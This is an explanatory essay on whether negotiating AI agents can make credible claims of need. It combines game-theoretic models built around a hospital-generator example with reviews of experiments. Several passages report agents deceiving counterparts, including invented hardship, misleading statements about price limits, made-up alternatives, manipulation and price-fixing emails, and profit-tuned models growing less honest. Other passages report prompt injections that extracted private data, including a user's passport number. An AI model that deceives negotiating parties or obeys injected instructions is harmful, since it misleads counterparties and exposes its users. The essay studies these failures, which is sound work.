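# Honest claims of need between negotiating AI agents

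## What a claim of need is and why it may be false

In a negotiation, a claim of need is a statement that the speaker's side would gain a great deal from getting what it asks for. The other side usually cannot check whether the claim is true. Economists have long studied this problem, and it now arises with AI agents because companies and private people have begun to let them negotiate. These agents are programs built on large language models that write messages, make offers and close deals without a human approving each step.

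*Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, ran among its own staff. Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. Each employee first told Claude in an interview what they wanted to trade and at what price, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then haggled in an office chat channel without anyone intervening and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Afterward, the employees met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

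Purchasing departments use AI negotiators at a larger scale. Walmart uses agents from Pactum, a firm that says they dealt with 2,000 suppliers at once and saved the retailer 3 percent on average, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. PYMNTS reported in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) that the shipping company Maersk and the telephone company Vodafone also use AI negotiators, and that the resulting contracts are binding. Researchers have also had AI agents negotiate with each other. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes a tournament at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with more than 180,000 such negotiations.

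An agent's principal is the person or organisation it negotiates for. The claimant is the agent that says its principal needs something, and the holder is the agent that decides whether to hand it over. Need means how much the claimant's principal would gain from getting the thing, and the holder cannot observe this gain.

### Two hospitals and a spare generator

Two hospitals have agreed to place a spare generator wherever it does the most good. The first hospital, the holder, has the generator, and keeping it there is worth 5 in their shared unit of benefit. The generator is worth 9 to the second hospital, the claimant, if the claimant's own backup has failed, and 3 if the claimant only wants another in reserve. The holder knows that these cases have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, but not which one is true. The holder's agent applies the agreement faithfully, while the claimant's agent works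 for its own hospital.

Without further information, the holder expects the generator to be worth 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.8 at the other hospital. That is less than 5, so the holder keeps it. The holder would give it up if it thought the probability of high need was above 1/3, slightly more than the current 0.3.

Suppose the claimant can now state its need and the holder believes every claim of high need. A claimant with low need would gain 3 by claiming high need and nothing by admitting the truth, so it would claim high need too. The holder can foresee that it will hear the same claim whether the need is high or low. The claim therefore leaves the odds at 0.3, and the holder ignores it.

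In game theory, a player's type is what it privately knows about itself, here whether its need is 9 or 3. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only its own strategy, given beliefs consistent with how the others behave. It is separating if different types behave differently and so reveal themselves, and pooling if they behave alike. The hospitals end up in a pooling equilibrium, in which both types claim high need and the holder ignores the claim.

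If the holder could rely on what it heard, the generator would move in three encounters out of ten, and each time a benefit of 9 would replace a benefit of 5. Without reliable claims, the two hospitals together therefore lose an average of 0.3 × (9 − 5) = 1.2 per encounter. This is also the most they could gain from any device that makes claims credible, before subtracting any losses from the device itself.

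A claim of need is hard to trust when the claimant could gain by lying; a claimant with nothing to gain from a lie can be believed without evidence. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with a job applicant, Sally, and an employer who does not know her ability. If a low-ability Sally would be miserable in the demanding job, she will describe herself truthfully. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, her description of herself carries no information. In this second case, Sally is in the same position as the hospital without the generator. When the two sides' interests partly agree, talk can convey some information.

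A statement is cheap talk if making it doesn't affect the sender's payoff and nobody can check it. Evidence, also called hard information, is something a claimant can show or withhold but cannot fake. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides by Sobel (2007), describes the difference using M(t), the set of messages available to a sender of type t. With cheap talk, this set is the same for every type, so the hospital with a need of 3 can send any message that the hospital with a need of 9 can send. With evidence, the set differs between types. In a third case, every type can send every message, but the sender's payoff depends on which message it sends, as when sending one costs money. Making a claim of need believable therefore requires changing what a low-need claimant can say or what it loses by saying it.

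### When need is better hidden

When the claimant has to pay for what it needs, it gains by understating its need rather than exaggerating it. Suppose that a supplier owns the generator, that giving it up costs the supplier 1, and that the two sides split the gain from a sale evenly. The even split is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, which is the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. When both sides measure their gains in money, the price is halfway between their reservation prices, the worst prices at which each would still agree. If the supplier knows that the buyer values the generator at 9, the price is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5. If it knows that the value is 3, the price is 2. A buyer with the higher value therefore saves 3 if the supplier believes it has the lower one.

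The table gives the net gain of the claimant's principal in both settings, depending on what the other side believes.

| True value | Placement, believed 9 | Placement, believed 3 | Sale, believed 9 | Sale, believed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 (refuses to pay 5) | 1 |

When the hospitals decide where to place the generator, both types want the holder to believe their need is 9. In the sale, both want the supplier to believe it is 3. Claimants exaggerate their need when it gives the other side a reason to help, and conceal it when it would weaken their bargaining position. A buyer who says "We could manage without it" gives no more information than an applicant for help who says "We are desperate."

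Many negotiations contain both motives, and an agent can confuse them. One employee in Project Deal had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent advertised for a bicycle, calling it the cowboy's last hope, and said in the same message that it had up to $100 to spend. A seller's agent asked for $75. The buyer's agent said its boots had holes in them, offered $55 and settled at $65. It had invented the hardship but disclosed its real budget, which a buyer usually has reason to conceal. It is impossible to tell from one sale whether the plea affected the price. In a parallel run of the market, with a weaker model selling, the same buyer got the same bicycle for $38.

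Controlled experiments show more concealment than this. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five language models bargain over groceries. In some trials, one agent knew both agents' price limits and the other knew only its own. One of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, also served as the judge. It saw the whole conversation and both limits, and graded how honestly the informed agent spoke about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete helpfulness even against its own interest. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the grade for statements that are misleading but technically true. One seller with a minimum of $1.29 offered its goods at $1.95 and called that a "fair price".

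This earned the informed agents nothing. In every model, the uninformed side took more than half of the gain because it usually opened with a demand beyond the other's limit, while the informed side made milder opening demands and conceded more. But when the researchers trained a small open model to maximise its profit, it struck better deals and became less honest. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models used a cruder tactic, making up alternatives to the deal on the table, which is another way of denying need.

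### How private information destroys good deals

A supplier that cannot trust buyers' claims of need must set its terms without knowing how great that need is. Suppose the supplier with a cost of 1 names a single final price. At 9, only the needy buyer accepts, and the supplier's expected gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. At 3, everyone accepts, and it gains 2. So it asks for 9, and in seven cases out of ten the buyer turns down a generator that is worth 3 to the buyer and 1 to the supplier. The expected waste is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. If the rules had committed both sides beforehand to a price of 2, every sale would go through and this waste would be avoided.

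In general no such repair exists. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an object. The two ranges of possible values overlap, every value within them can occur, either party may refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no bargaining rules produce a sale in exactly those cases where the buyer values the object more. The proof covers all bargaining rules because any equilibrium under them can be reproduced by an incentive compatible procedure, in which both parties report their values to a broker and neither gains by misreporting. A buyer with a high value will report it only if doing so leaves the buyer at least as well off as claiming a lower value would. The seller needs a matching inducement not to overstate, and the gains from trade are too small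 to pay for both.

In their worked example, each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the best possible rules, a sale happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. About 44 percent of the mutually beneficial sales are lost, but these are the ones with the smallest gains, so only about 16 percent of the total gain is lost. Both sides can reach this optimum by naming a price at the same time and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with value v asks for 2v/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12. A seller who values the item at 0.5 therefore asks for 0.58, and a buyer who values it at 0.7 bids 0.55. Because the seller overstated its value and the buyer understated its own, they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2.

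The theorem can fail when only a few isolated values are possible, as Myerson and Satterthwaite point out. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, also found that efficient trade can be possible when the value of money to a party depends on whether that party gets the good. Language models have also tended to agree more readily than theory predicts for ruthless players. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (2024), by Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, early agents traded about 92 percent of the time, against an upper bound of about 74 percent in related theoretical models.

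Agents can reach agreement in nearly every negotiation and still lose part of the attainable gain to delay. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer knew the demand for a product and the seller did not. The agents agreed in 98.9 percent of them but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. When waiting was costly, the delay lost them 21 to 34 percent of the attainable gain. Other negotiations fail outright. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reproduces a conversation between two Claude agents who both knew that a mutually profitable price existed. The seller's cost was 35 and the buyer's value was 41.4, but the seller proposed 70, the buyer proposed 32, and both ended with nothing.

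### What changes when the negotiators are AI agents

None of the theory so far depends on who does the talking. Four features of AI agents nevertheless alter the problem.

An AI agent can plead hardship to 2,000 suppliers in an afternoon, each time in different words, where a buyer once needed a staff to do it. An agent may also disclose a need that it is trying to conceal. One of the tournament entries that Walsh describes did well by prompt injection. It sent messages that the opposing model treated as instructions, so the model gave away its private information.

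Agents are also easy to copy. Anthropic ran each employee's agent in four parallel markets, and an operator can just as easily retire an agent with a record of false claims and start an identical one under a new name. A reputation for honesty is worth little unless it is tied to something harder to replace, such as the principal.

An agent is a program, so outsiders can in principle inspect its code and instructions or test how it behaves when lying would be advantageous, which nobody can do with a human negotiator. This is attractive because it seems to examine the source of the claim directly.

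A false claim may also start with a principal who misinforms its own agent. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) gives the example of a user who wants a funny email from an assistant that plays down humour, and who can get one by overstating how much humour matters. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) proved that users of agents that learn from repeated play often have an incentive to misinform them. In one example, two firms each have a production cost of 1/2 per unit, and their agents choose how much to produce. If both firms report their costs truthfully, each earns 1/36. If one firm tells its agent that the cost is 3/8, that agent produces more, the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. When both firms choose their reports strategically, they settle on a declared cost of 2/5 and each earns 1/50, less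 than with truthful reports.

A principal can misstate its urgency in the same way. Liang and Xu distinguish the actual cost of delay to the principal from the patience stated in the agent's prompt, which the principal can set freely. In their experiments, the stated patience accounted for 90 percent of the variation that the design could explain in how the gain was split. A hospital with an urgent need can therefore use an agent that negotiates as if the hospital could wait. Likewise, if the second hospital's staff falsely record that its backup has failed, their agent will request the generator in good faith, and an inspection of its code will find nothing wrong.

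## What unsupported claims can convey

Unsupported claims can convey part of the truth when the claimant wants only slightly more than the holder would willingly give. Economists have worked out how much of the truth they can convey, and how that changes when the claimant has several needs to compare or dislikes lying.

### How much a biased claimant can say

Suppose the hospitals share the generator's running time instead of placing the generator with one of them. The claimant's need is a number between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and only the claimant knows it. The holder wants to lend a share of the running time equal to the need. The claimant wants a share that is larger by a fixed amount b, but not unlimited hours, because it has to supply fuel and staff for them. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the share it wanted and the share the holder lends. Crawford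 and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a general model of this kind, which textbooks usually illustrate with these assumptions.

Exact figures are not credible here. If the holder believed them, a claimant with a need of 0.4 and a b of 0.1 would report 0.5, and other claimants would inflate their figures in the same way. Rougher statements can still be credible. Crawford and Sobel proved that the speaker in effect divides the range of possible needs into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true need.

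When b is 0.1, the claimant can credibly say only whether its need is below or above 0.3. The holder then lends the average need in the stated range, which is 0.15 for the lower range and 0.65 for the upper. A claimant with a need of 0.2 would like 0.3. It tells the truth because the loan it gets is 0.15 too small, while the loan it would get by lying is 0.35 too large. A claimant with a need of exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two loans, so it is indifferent. Claimants stay honest because they can't exaggerate slightly, and a large exaggeration would get them more hours than they want.

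The same indifference must hold at every boundary, so each interval is 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest interval has width w, then N intervals have a combined width of Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, N intervals fit only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The table shows the largest number of distinguishable statements for several values of b.

| b | Statements | Boundaries between them | Holder's average squared error |
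|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 7 | six, from 0.02 to 0.74 | 0.003 |

Statements become vaguer as the claimed need rises, so the holder can learn the size of a small need quite precisely but not that of a serious one. When b is 0.01, the lowest statement covers needs up to 0.02, while the highest covers everything above 0.74.

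This vagueness also hurts the claimant. Its average loss is the holder's squared error plus the square of b, which is 0.041 when b is 0.1. If it could commit in advance to reporting its exact need, its loss would be only 0.01. Claimants therefore have their own reason to want a way to make their claims believable, even though each would like to lie once it knows its need.

Communication can also fail when b is small. If the holder expects the claimant's words to carry no information, it ignores them, and the claimant then has no reason to choose them carefully. This outcome is an equilibrium at every value of b. Two agents that have never dealt with each other have no shared usage that would rule it out.

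In the original problem, where the generator goes to one hospital or the other, a claimant with low need gains 3 from a successful lie and has no reason to fear getting too much. Its claims would become credible if its agent gave enough weight to the other hospital's loss. Suppose the agent counts each unit lost by the holder's hospital as w units lost by its own. A claimant with low need then gains 3 − 5w from getting the generator, which is negative once w exceeds 0.6. A claimant with high need gains 9 − 5w, which is positive even if the agent values both hospitals equally. The holder could therefore believe every claim from an agent whose weight is above 0.6. But the holder would have to know the weight, and the agent's own hospital has little reason to set it that high.

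### Ranking one's own needs

*Comparative Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) shows that a claimant can sometimes credibly say which of two needs is greater, even when nobody would believe its claims about the size of either.

Suppose the second hospital asks for both generator time and the loan of nurses. The two needs are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The holder grants an amount of each equal to the need it expects. The claimant's benefit from each is its need multiplied by the amount granted, so it always wants more of both. A claim about either need alone therefore gives the holder no information, and the holder grants 1/2 of each.

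Now the claimant says it needs the generator more than the nurses. The larger of two such needs averages 2/3 and the smaller 1/3, so the holder grants 2/3 of the running time and 1/3 of the nurses. If the needs are 0.9 for the generator and 0.3 for the nurses, the claimant gets 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.7. The false ranking would give it 0.5, and saying nothing would give it 0.6. The claimant tells the truth because it can exaggerate one need only by understating the other.

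The ranking reduces the holder's average squared error for each need from 0.083 to 0.056. When n needs are ranked, the error is 1/(6(n + 1)). A full ranking of nine needs reduces it to 0.017, about what a claimant with b = 0.05 could achieve by describing a single need.

A claimant's ranking of its needs can inform the holder only if the claimant wants at least two things the holder can grant, and the holder doesn't already know which matters more. If every hospital values a generator far above extra nurses, they will all rank the generator first and the holder will learn nothing. A ranking also doesn't show how great the needs are. A hospital with needs of 0.9 and 0.8 gives the same ranking as one with needs of 0.2 and 0.1.

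AI agents can make good use of a ranking once they have one. In one experiment in *Who Should Know What?*, two agents with complementary stocks of two resources exchanged up to eight messages about a trade. Some agents knew only their own values for the resources. Others also knew which resource their counterpart valued more, or the counterpart's exact values. The researchers wrote this information into the prompts and it was always true, so the experiment measures how useful a ranking is when agents believe it, not whether they would believe one. It also concerns how self-interested parties value resources in a trade, not appeals for help.

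Exact values did not always produce better results than rankings. Pairs of GPT-6 Sol agents achieved 97.7 percent of the possible gain with rankings and 90.8 percent with exact values. Claude Sonnet 5 agents improved on average, from 72.1 percent with rankings to 85.6 percent with exact values, but in one set of their conversations they did worse with exact values than with rankings. When the agents knew only their own values, they swapped one unit for one and got half the possible gain. With rankings, they swapped two for two and got all of it. With exact values, one agent could tell how much it could demand and obtained two units for one. That agent did better, but the pair's total fell to 75 percent of the possible gain.

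Losses were larger in auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Agents with partial information knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. When agents learned the exact figures instead, Claude Opus 5.5's share of the possible gain fell from 94.6 to 64.1 percent, because buyers offered less than sellers demanded. A claimant that ranks its needs but doesn't disclose their size may therefore reach a better joint outcome than one that discloses everything, depending on which model it negotiates with.

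### What an aversion to lying changes

In the cheap-talk model, lying carries no penalty in itself. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added one, which may be a guilty conscience, a fine or the effort of keeping a story straight. This penalty makes claims informative without making them accurate.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the claimant gains 1 for each unit by which the holder raises its estimate of the need, and loses (c/2)d² by overstating the need by d. Because the loss rises with the square of the exaggeration, a claimant who exaggerates very slightly loses almost nothing. If the holder took claims at face value, every claimant would therefore exaggerate up to the point where going further would lose as much as it gained, which is d = 1/c. When c is 5, every claimant overstates by 0.2. The holder knows this, so it subtracts 0.2 and learns the exact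 need.

Each claimant loses 0.1 by exaggerating, even though the exaggeration fools nobody. A claimant that states its true need while others exaggerate is at a disadvantage, because the holder still subtracts 0.2 and underestimates that need. The standard exaggeration is larger when the aversion to lying is weaker.

In this version a claim can be as large as the claimant likes, but real language has a strongest plea, and claimants with very high needs cannot exaggerate beyond it. Kartik showed that with such a limit, some of them make the same extreme claim, however much they lose by lying. The holder can again tell modest needs apart better than grave ones.

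Each hospital has either high or low need and can claim either one. Whether its claim is honest depends on k, the cost of falsely claiming high need. If k is above 3, a hospital with low need will not lie, and the hospitals achieve the full gain of 1.2 per encounter.

If k is 2, a claimant with low need gains by lying whenever the holder is sure to believe the claim, so the holder cannot always believe it. In equilibrium, the claimant with low need lies six times out of seven. A claim of high need is then true with probability 1/3, which leaves the holder indifferent between keeping the generator and handing it over, and the holder hands it over after two out of three such claims. On average, the generator does no more good than if it had never moved. The average lying cost is 0.7 × 6/7 × 2 = 1.2 per encounter. If this cost is a real burden, the hospitals are worse off than they would be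 with no lying cost.

Anyone who imposes such a cost must also decide what counts as a false claim. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) distinguishes a lying cost, which grows as a statement moves further from the one the language prescribes for the speaker's situation, from a deception cost, which grows with the gap between what the listener comes to believe and what the speaker believes.

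The distinction matters because language is imperfect. Suppose a request form asks only whether the backup has failed. A hospital whose backup still works but will run out of fuel tonight has to answer no, which is true but misleads the holder. If every agent overstates its need by 0.2 and the holder subtracts 0.2, the statements are false but deceive nobody.

In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, a higher lying cost reduces exaggeration but leaves the listener less well informed, because the speaker sticks to the literal answer despite its defects. A higher deception cost makes the speaker correct for those defects but exaggerate more. Suppose the speaker knows its need exactly and the error in the language varies as much as the need does. With a lying cost of 1 and no deception cost, half of the listener's original uncertainty, measured as variance, remains, and the speaker overstates by 0.5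 standard deviations on average. Adding a deception cost of 10 cuts the remaining uncertainty to about 1 percent and raises the average overstatement to 0.91 standard deviations. The model's most efficient policies for near-complete disclosure combine a high deception cost with some tolerance for literal untruth.

### Whether training can supply the aversion

Developers could in principle make an agent averse to lying by training it to be honest. For claims of need, that training must cover honesty toward the other negotiating party, not only toward the agent's own principal. Developers' published rules have differed on this point.

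Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation but should not represent that party's interests. The constitution also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. The honesty section of OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec was narrower. It covered the assistant's own honesty with its user, while other rules covered helping that user with deceptive tasks.

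Honesty can be useful even if only some agents are honest. Suppose that a share h of claimants' agents never lie and the rest always claim high need. The holder should act on a claim when the probability that it is true is above 1/3. In the hospitals' case, this requires 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − h)) to exceed 1/3, which happens when h is above 1/7. The average gain per encounter is then 1.2 − 1.4(1 − h), which is 0.5 if half of the agents are honest and 1.06 if nine in ten are.

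The threshold is low because the holder was almost willing to part with the generator anyway. If high need had a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.3, more than 78 percent of agents would have to be honest before the holder should respond.

The holder also cannot assume that the share of honest agents is fixed, because principals choose their agents. Once the holder begins to believe claims, a hospital with low need gains 3 by choosing an agent that will lie. General trust in AI agents would therefore lead principals to choose more dishonest ones, which would destroy that trust. The holder would want proof of which model it is dealing with, and evidence that this model stays honest when a principal instructs it to win.

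### What agents say about prices and costs

Bargaining experiments give reason to doubt that current training does much to deter lying. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran 80 trials with each of five models in each information condition, and the informed agents were mostly misleading about their own price limits. The main judge rated Claude Opus 4.7 the least honest model overall, and a second judge, GLM 5.2, agreed. In one negotiation, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller misrepresented its costs twice, once by naming a minimum price about $1 above its real one. Overstating a minimum price is the seller's counterpart to a false claim of need, because the seller is claiming that it cannot afford to concede.

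The agents on the other side were mildly credulous. The judge graded how readily they accepted claims they could not check, from 0 (complete distrust) to 4 (trust even against their own interest). A grade of 2 meant that an agent evaluated claims critically, and 3 that it tended to trust them without pushing back. When only one agent knew both limits, the uninformed agent averaged between 2.25 and 2.69. When neither agent knew the other's limit, most grades were slightly below 2, although GLM 5.2 rated the sellers as more trusting.

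To test whether conversation affected prices, the researchers repeated some of the bargaining with GPT-5.2 and let the agents exchange only offers. The uninformed buyer's advantage shrank by about half, while the uninformed seller's hardly changed. The offers therefore accounted for most of the uninformed agents' advantage, though conversation contributed to the buyer's.

Their training experiment bears more directly on lying costs. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, for profit, and its honesty grade fell by 0.35 when it trained as a buyer and by up to 0.72 when it trained as a seller. In one version, the trained seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyers lost money by agreeing. Without messages, the trained buyer lost almost all of its price advantage, which suggests that it had learned to use messages to get better prices. The trained seller kept its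 high prices without messages but closed 2.5 percent of its deals instead of 63 percent. An operator that tunes an agent on profits can therefore weaken whatever honesty the developer instilled, at least in a model of this size.

*EvoEmo* (2025) describes a similar drift in sellers whose emotional strategies the researchers optimised for payoff. These agents threatened to raise the price after five more rounds, offered a good price only to "immediate decision-makers" and made false claims about the product's condition or the demand for it. These claims were about the goods and the market, not the seller's own circumstances.

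Invented alternatives were less common. In *LLM Rationalis?*, each model negotiated the price of a house against itself 100 times. OpenAI's o4-mini made up an alternative to the deal in 7 percent of cases and GPT-4.1-nano in 5 percent, compared with 3 percent for human negotiators. But several of the models, when selling, often revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions.

The same experiment varied the agents' real time pressure and alternatives, but their behavior mostly didn't reflect either. Sellers with a weak position still opened at the top of the range. When an agent's offers don't depend on its actual position, a holder that distrusts its words can't infer its need from its offers either.

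Agents also often act against their stated intentions. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the rules of simple group games and a public announcement of what each player would do. The models then chose differently from their own announcement in 56.6 percent of scenarios. The researchers had assigned these announcements, so the agents were breaking promises they had not chosen to make, and the promises concerned future actions rather than need. Still, most of the models' reasoning contained no acknowledgment that they were breaking a promise, and an aversion to lying cannot restrain an agent that does not notice the conflict between what it said and what it does.

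### What agents say about need

The first experiments on need itself tested feigned desperation. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 play three games: dividing $100, exchanging resources and haggling over an object. They told one copy to "fake being desperate" and beg for more, and gave the other ordinary instructions. Each pairing played 80 games of each kind. The begging agent did better in all three games, and the researchers reported that its payoff improved by up to 20 percent.

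In the division of $100, an agent without special instructions almost never got more than half when it moved second, but a desperate one often did, even though its plea had no bearing on anything the other agent was supposed to want. An agent that humiliated and insulted its opponent also got the larger share in 82 percent of the games that did not end in a tie, but its average payoff hardly rose because the two sides more often failed to agree and got nothing.

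A later test with models somewhat newer than GPT-4 found a more limited effect. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025) used the same haggling game, in which the object costs the seller 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer. Six models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, played 1,737 rounds in various personas. The table gives average prices for four of the personas, each based on about 250 rounds.

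| Persona | Price paid as buyer | Price received as seller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.99 | 47.54 |
| Desperate | 46.74 | 47.50 |
| Competitive | 46.38 | 55.96 |
| Altruistic | 52.33 | 43.63 |

Begging saved buyers about 4 units, roughly as much as aggressive bargaining did. It gained sellers nothing on average, while aggressive bargaining gained them 8. This difference may partly result from how the instructions were worded. In the one game that Jeon and colleagues reproduce, the desperate seller had instructions to beg in order to spend less, which only makes sense for a buyer.

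That game also shows how a plea can work on an agent that distrusts it. In its private reasoning, the buyer at first dismissed the seller's emotional appeal as a tactic. Several offers later, the seller, whose cost was 40, said that it was on its knees, that 50 was its lowest possible price and that it would otherwise default on its loans. The buyer reasoned, "Their emotional state suggests this is truly their bottom line", and accepted.

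A begging buyer usually claims both that it needs the object and that it cannot pay much for it. The first claim should raise the price and the second should lower it. These experiments cannot show which claim influenced the seller, or whether the seller responded only to the emotional tone, so they do not contradict the rule that buyers should hide their need.

Tone seems to matter. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) gave negotiating agents different emotions and found that sellers reduced their demands much faster against angry buyers than against happy ones, but the angry buyers almost never closed a deal. Faster concessions are therefore a poor measure of success, and the same caution applies to studies of pleading that report only the prices of completed sales.

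Current agents may be harder to rush. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), agents from 17 models negotiated for a user against a counterparty that applied different kinds of pressure. Urgent language raised the rate of breaches, such as disclosing private details, by only 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. Instructions hidden in the counterparty's message raised it by 16 points. One agent gave out its user's passport number because a fake compliance check demanded it. These results are about protecting a user's information, however, and an agent that does so under pressure might still give a better price to a counterparty that sounds needy.

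All of these agents spoke as their instructions or an experimenter's script required. In the Vending-Bench Arena simulation, by contrast, nobody tells the agents to plead or deceive. Typically four agents each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and goes out of business after ten days of unpaid fees. The agents compete for customers but can email each other and transfer money or goods, so an agent that runs short of money has a reason to ask a rival for help.

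In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,583 emails that 13 models wrote in 20 such years. They classified 12.6 percent as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices. About two thirds of the misaligned emails contained false claims. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 percent and did not rise or fall with capability.

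Misaligned emails were more common when the sender's stock was low, with an odds ratio of 1.58. If 12 percent of an agent's emails were misaligned in normal times, low stock would raise the figure to about 18 percent. This result is fragile, because the ratio fell to 1.36 and 1.31 when two other models judged the emails, and both margins of error included the possibility of no effect. Falling revenue had no clear association with misaligned emails, but the researchers could measure it for only 196 emails.

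The increase under low stock came from manipulation, where the ratio was 8.61, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 39. False factual claims did not become noticeably more likely (ratio 1.07). Agents that were short of goods seem to have put more pressure on others without telling more checkable lies. Manipulation here included artificial urgency, but also presenting unfair terms as generous and exploiting a rival's distress, so it is unclear how much of this pressure consisted of exaggerated need.

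Many of the false claims may not have been lies. Most concerned past payments or deliveries. Agents could have checked all 137 false statements about payments against the bank ledger, and in 73 percent of these cases the agent had consulted it within the preceding simulated day. Li and colleagues had summaries of the agent's reasoning for 131 emails with false claims, and their main judge found no explicit intention to deceive in any of these summaries. The summaries may omit such intentions, and the same judge found signs of knowing misrepresentation behind 69 other emails whose text had looked harmless. Still, training an agent to avoid lying would do little to prevent false claims that it makes sincerely after misreading its own records.

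Agents also tended to answer false claims with false claims. An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a rival was more likely to send one back (odds ratio 1.65), and the association remained when the researchers compared each agent with its own usual behavior. An agent's honesty toward one counterparty may therefore be a poor guide to its honesty toward another.

The study provides the least evidence about the plainest statements of need. The researchers used a program to check exact claims about prices, stock and past actions against the simulator's records, but they excluded approximate language such as "broke" and "low cash". An agent that claimed to be "broke" with $2,000 in the bank would have passed the factual check.

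## What can be proved about a need

An agent that claims to be broke could show its bank balance. If agents cannot alter their balances, one with plenty of money cannot show a low balance, so the claim is no longer cheap talk. But few needs can be proved with a single figure. "Our hospital needs the generator" combines several claims, and each requires a different kind of proof.

| Part of the claim | What could prove it | What the proof leaves open |
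|---|---|---|
| The agent speaks for the hospital | The hospital's digital signature | Whether the agent's authority covers this request |
| The facts are as stated (an outage, fuel stock, deadline or diagnosis) | A signed record from whoever measured or decided them | Whether the record is right |
| The hospital has no alternative | Refusals from other suppliers, or a full register of spare generators | Whether another source exists |
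| The hospital would suffer badly without it | Records of the patients at risk | How to weigh their harm against the holder's |

### Who is asking

A signature made with the hospital's secret key shows only that somebody with access to the key approved the message. Bu (2026), in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, a working draft for internet engineers, separates several questions, including who authorised a task, which running agent is acting and how much authority it has. Proof of one does not establish the others. If the second hospital has authorised an agent only to buy bandages, the agent's credentials will still look valid when it asks for a generator. Bu therefore wants designers to specify, for each claim, who checks it, how the checker knows it is still current, and what happens if the check fails.

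*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) describes a prototype in which agents prove their identities and exchange signed statements from third parties at the start of a conversation. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives regulators and model auditors as examples of these third parties. It also warns of sybil attacks, in which one operator uses many identities. Without reliable identities, one hospital could send five pleas under five names.

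### A signed record of the fuel reserve

Suppose the second hospital is running on its own backup generator and says it has less than 12 hours of fuel left. The spare generator comes with a full tank, so it is worth 9 to a hospital that is about to run out and 3 to any other.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes standards for the web, has a standard for signed digital records called verifiable credentials. Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, define the main roles. An issuer creates the credential, a "holder" keeps and presents it, and a verifier checks it. Confusingly, the credential's "holder" is here the claimant, while the agent with the generator is the verifier. The exchange could go as follows:

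1. A fuel-monitoring company, the issuer, reads the hospital's tank at 14:00. It writes a record containing the hospital's identifier, the reserve of 7 hours, the time of the reading and an expiry time of 16:00.
2. The company computes a signature from the record and a private key that only the company has. Changing any character of the record makes the signature invalid.
3. The claimant stores the record and sends it to the other hospital's agent with its request.
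4. That agent replies with a random number. The claimant signs the number with the hospital's own key, whose public counterpart appears in the record. This shows that the claimant has not simply copied another hospital's record.
5. The other hospital's agent checks the company's signature against the company's public key. It also checks the expiry time and whether the company has withdrawn the record.

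If every check succeeds, the holder knows that this company issued this record about this hospital and that nobody has altered it, but it still doesn't know that the tank contains 7 hours of fuel. Sporny and colleagues distinguish verification, which establishes that a credential is authentic and current, from validation, in which the verifier decides whether the claims are good enough to rely on. The standard covers only verification in detail.

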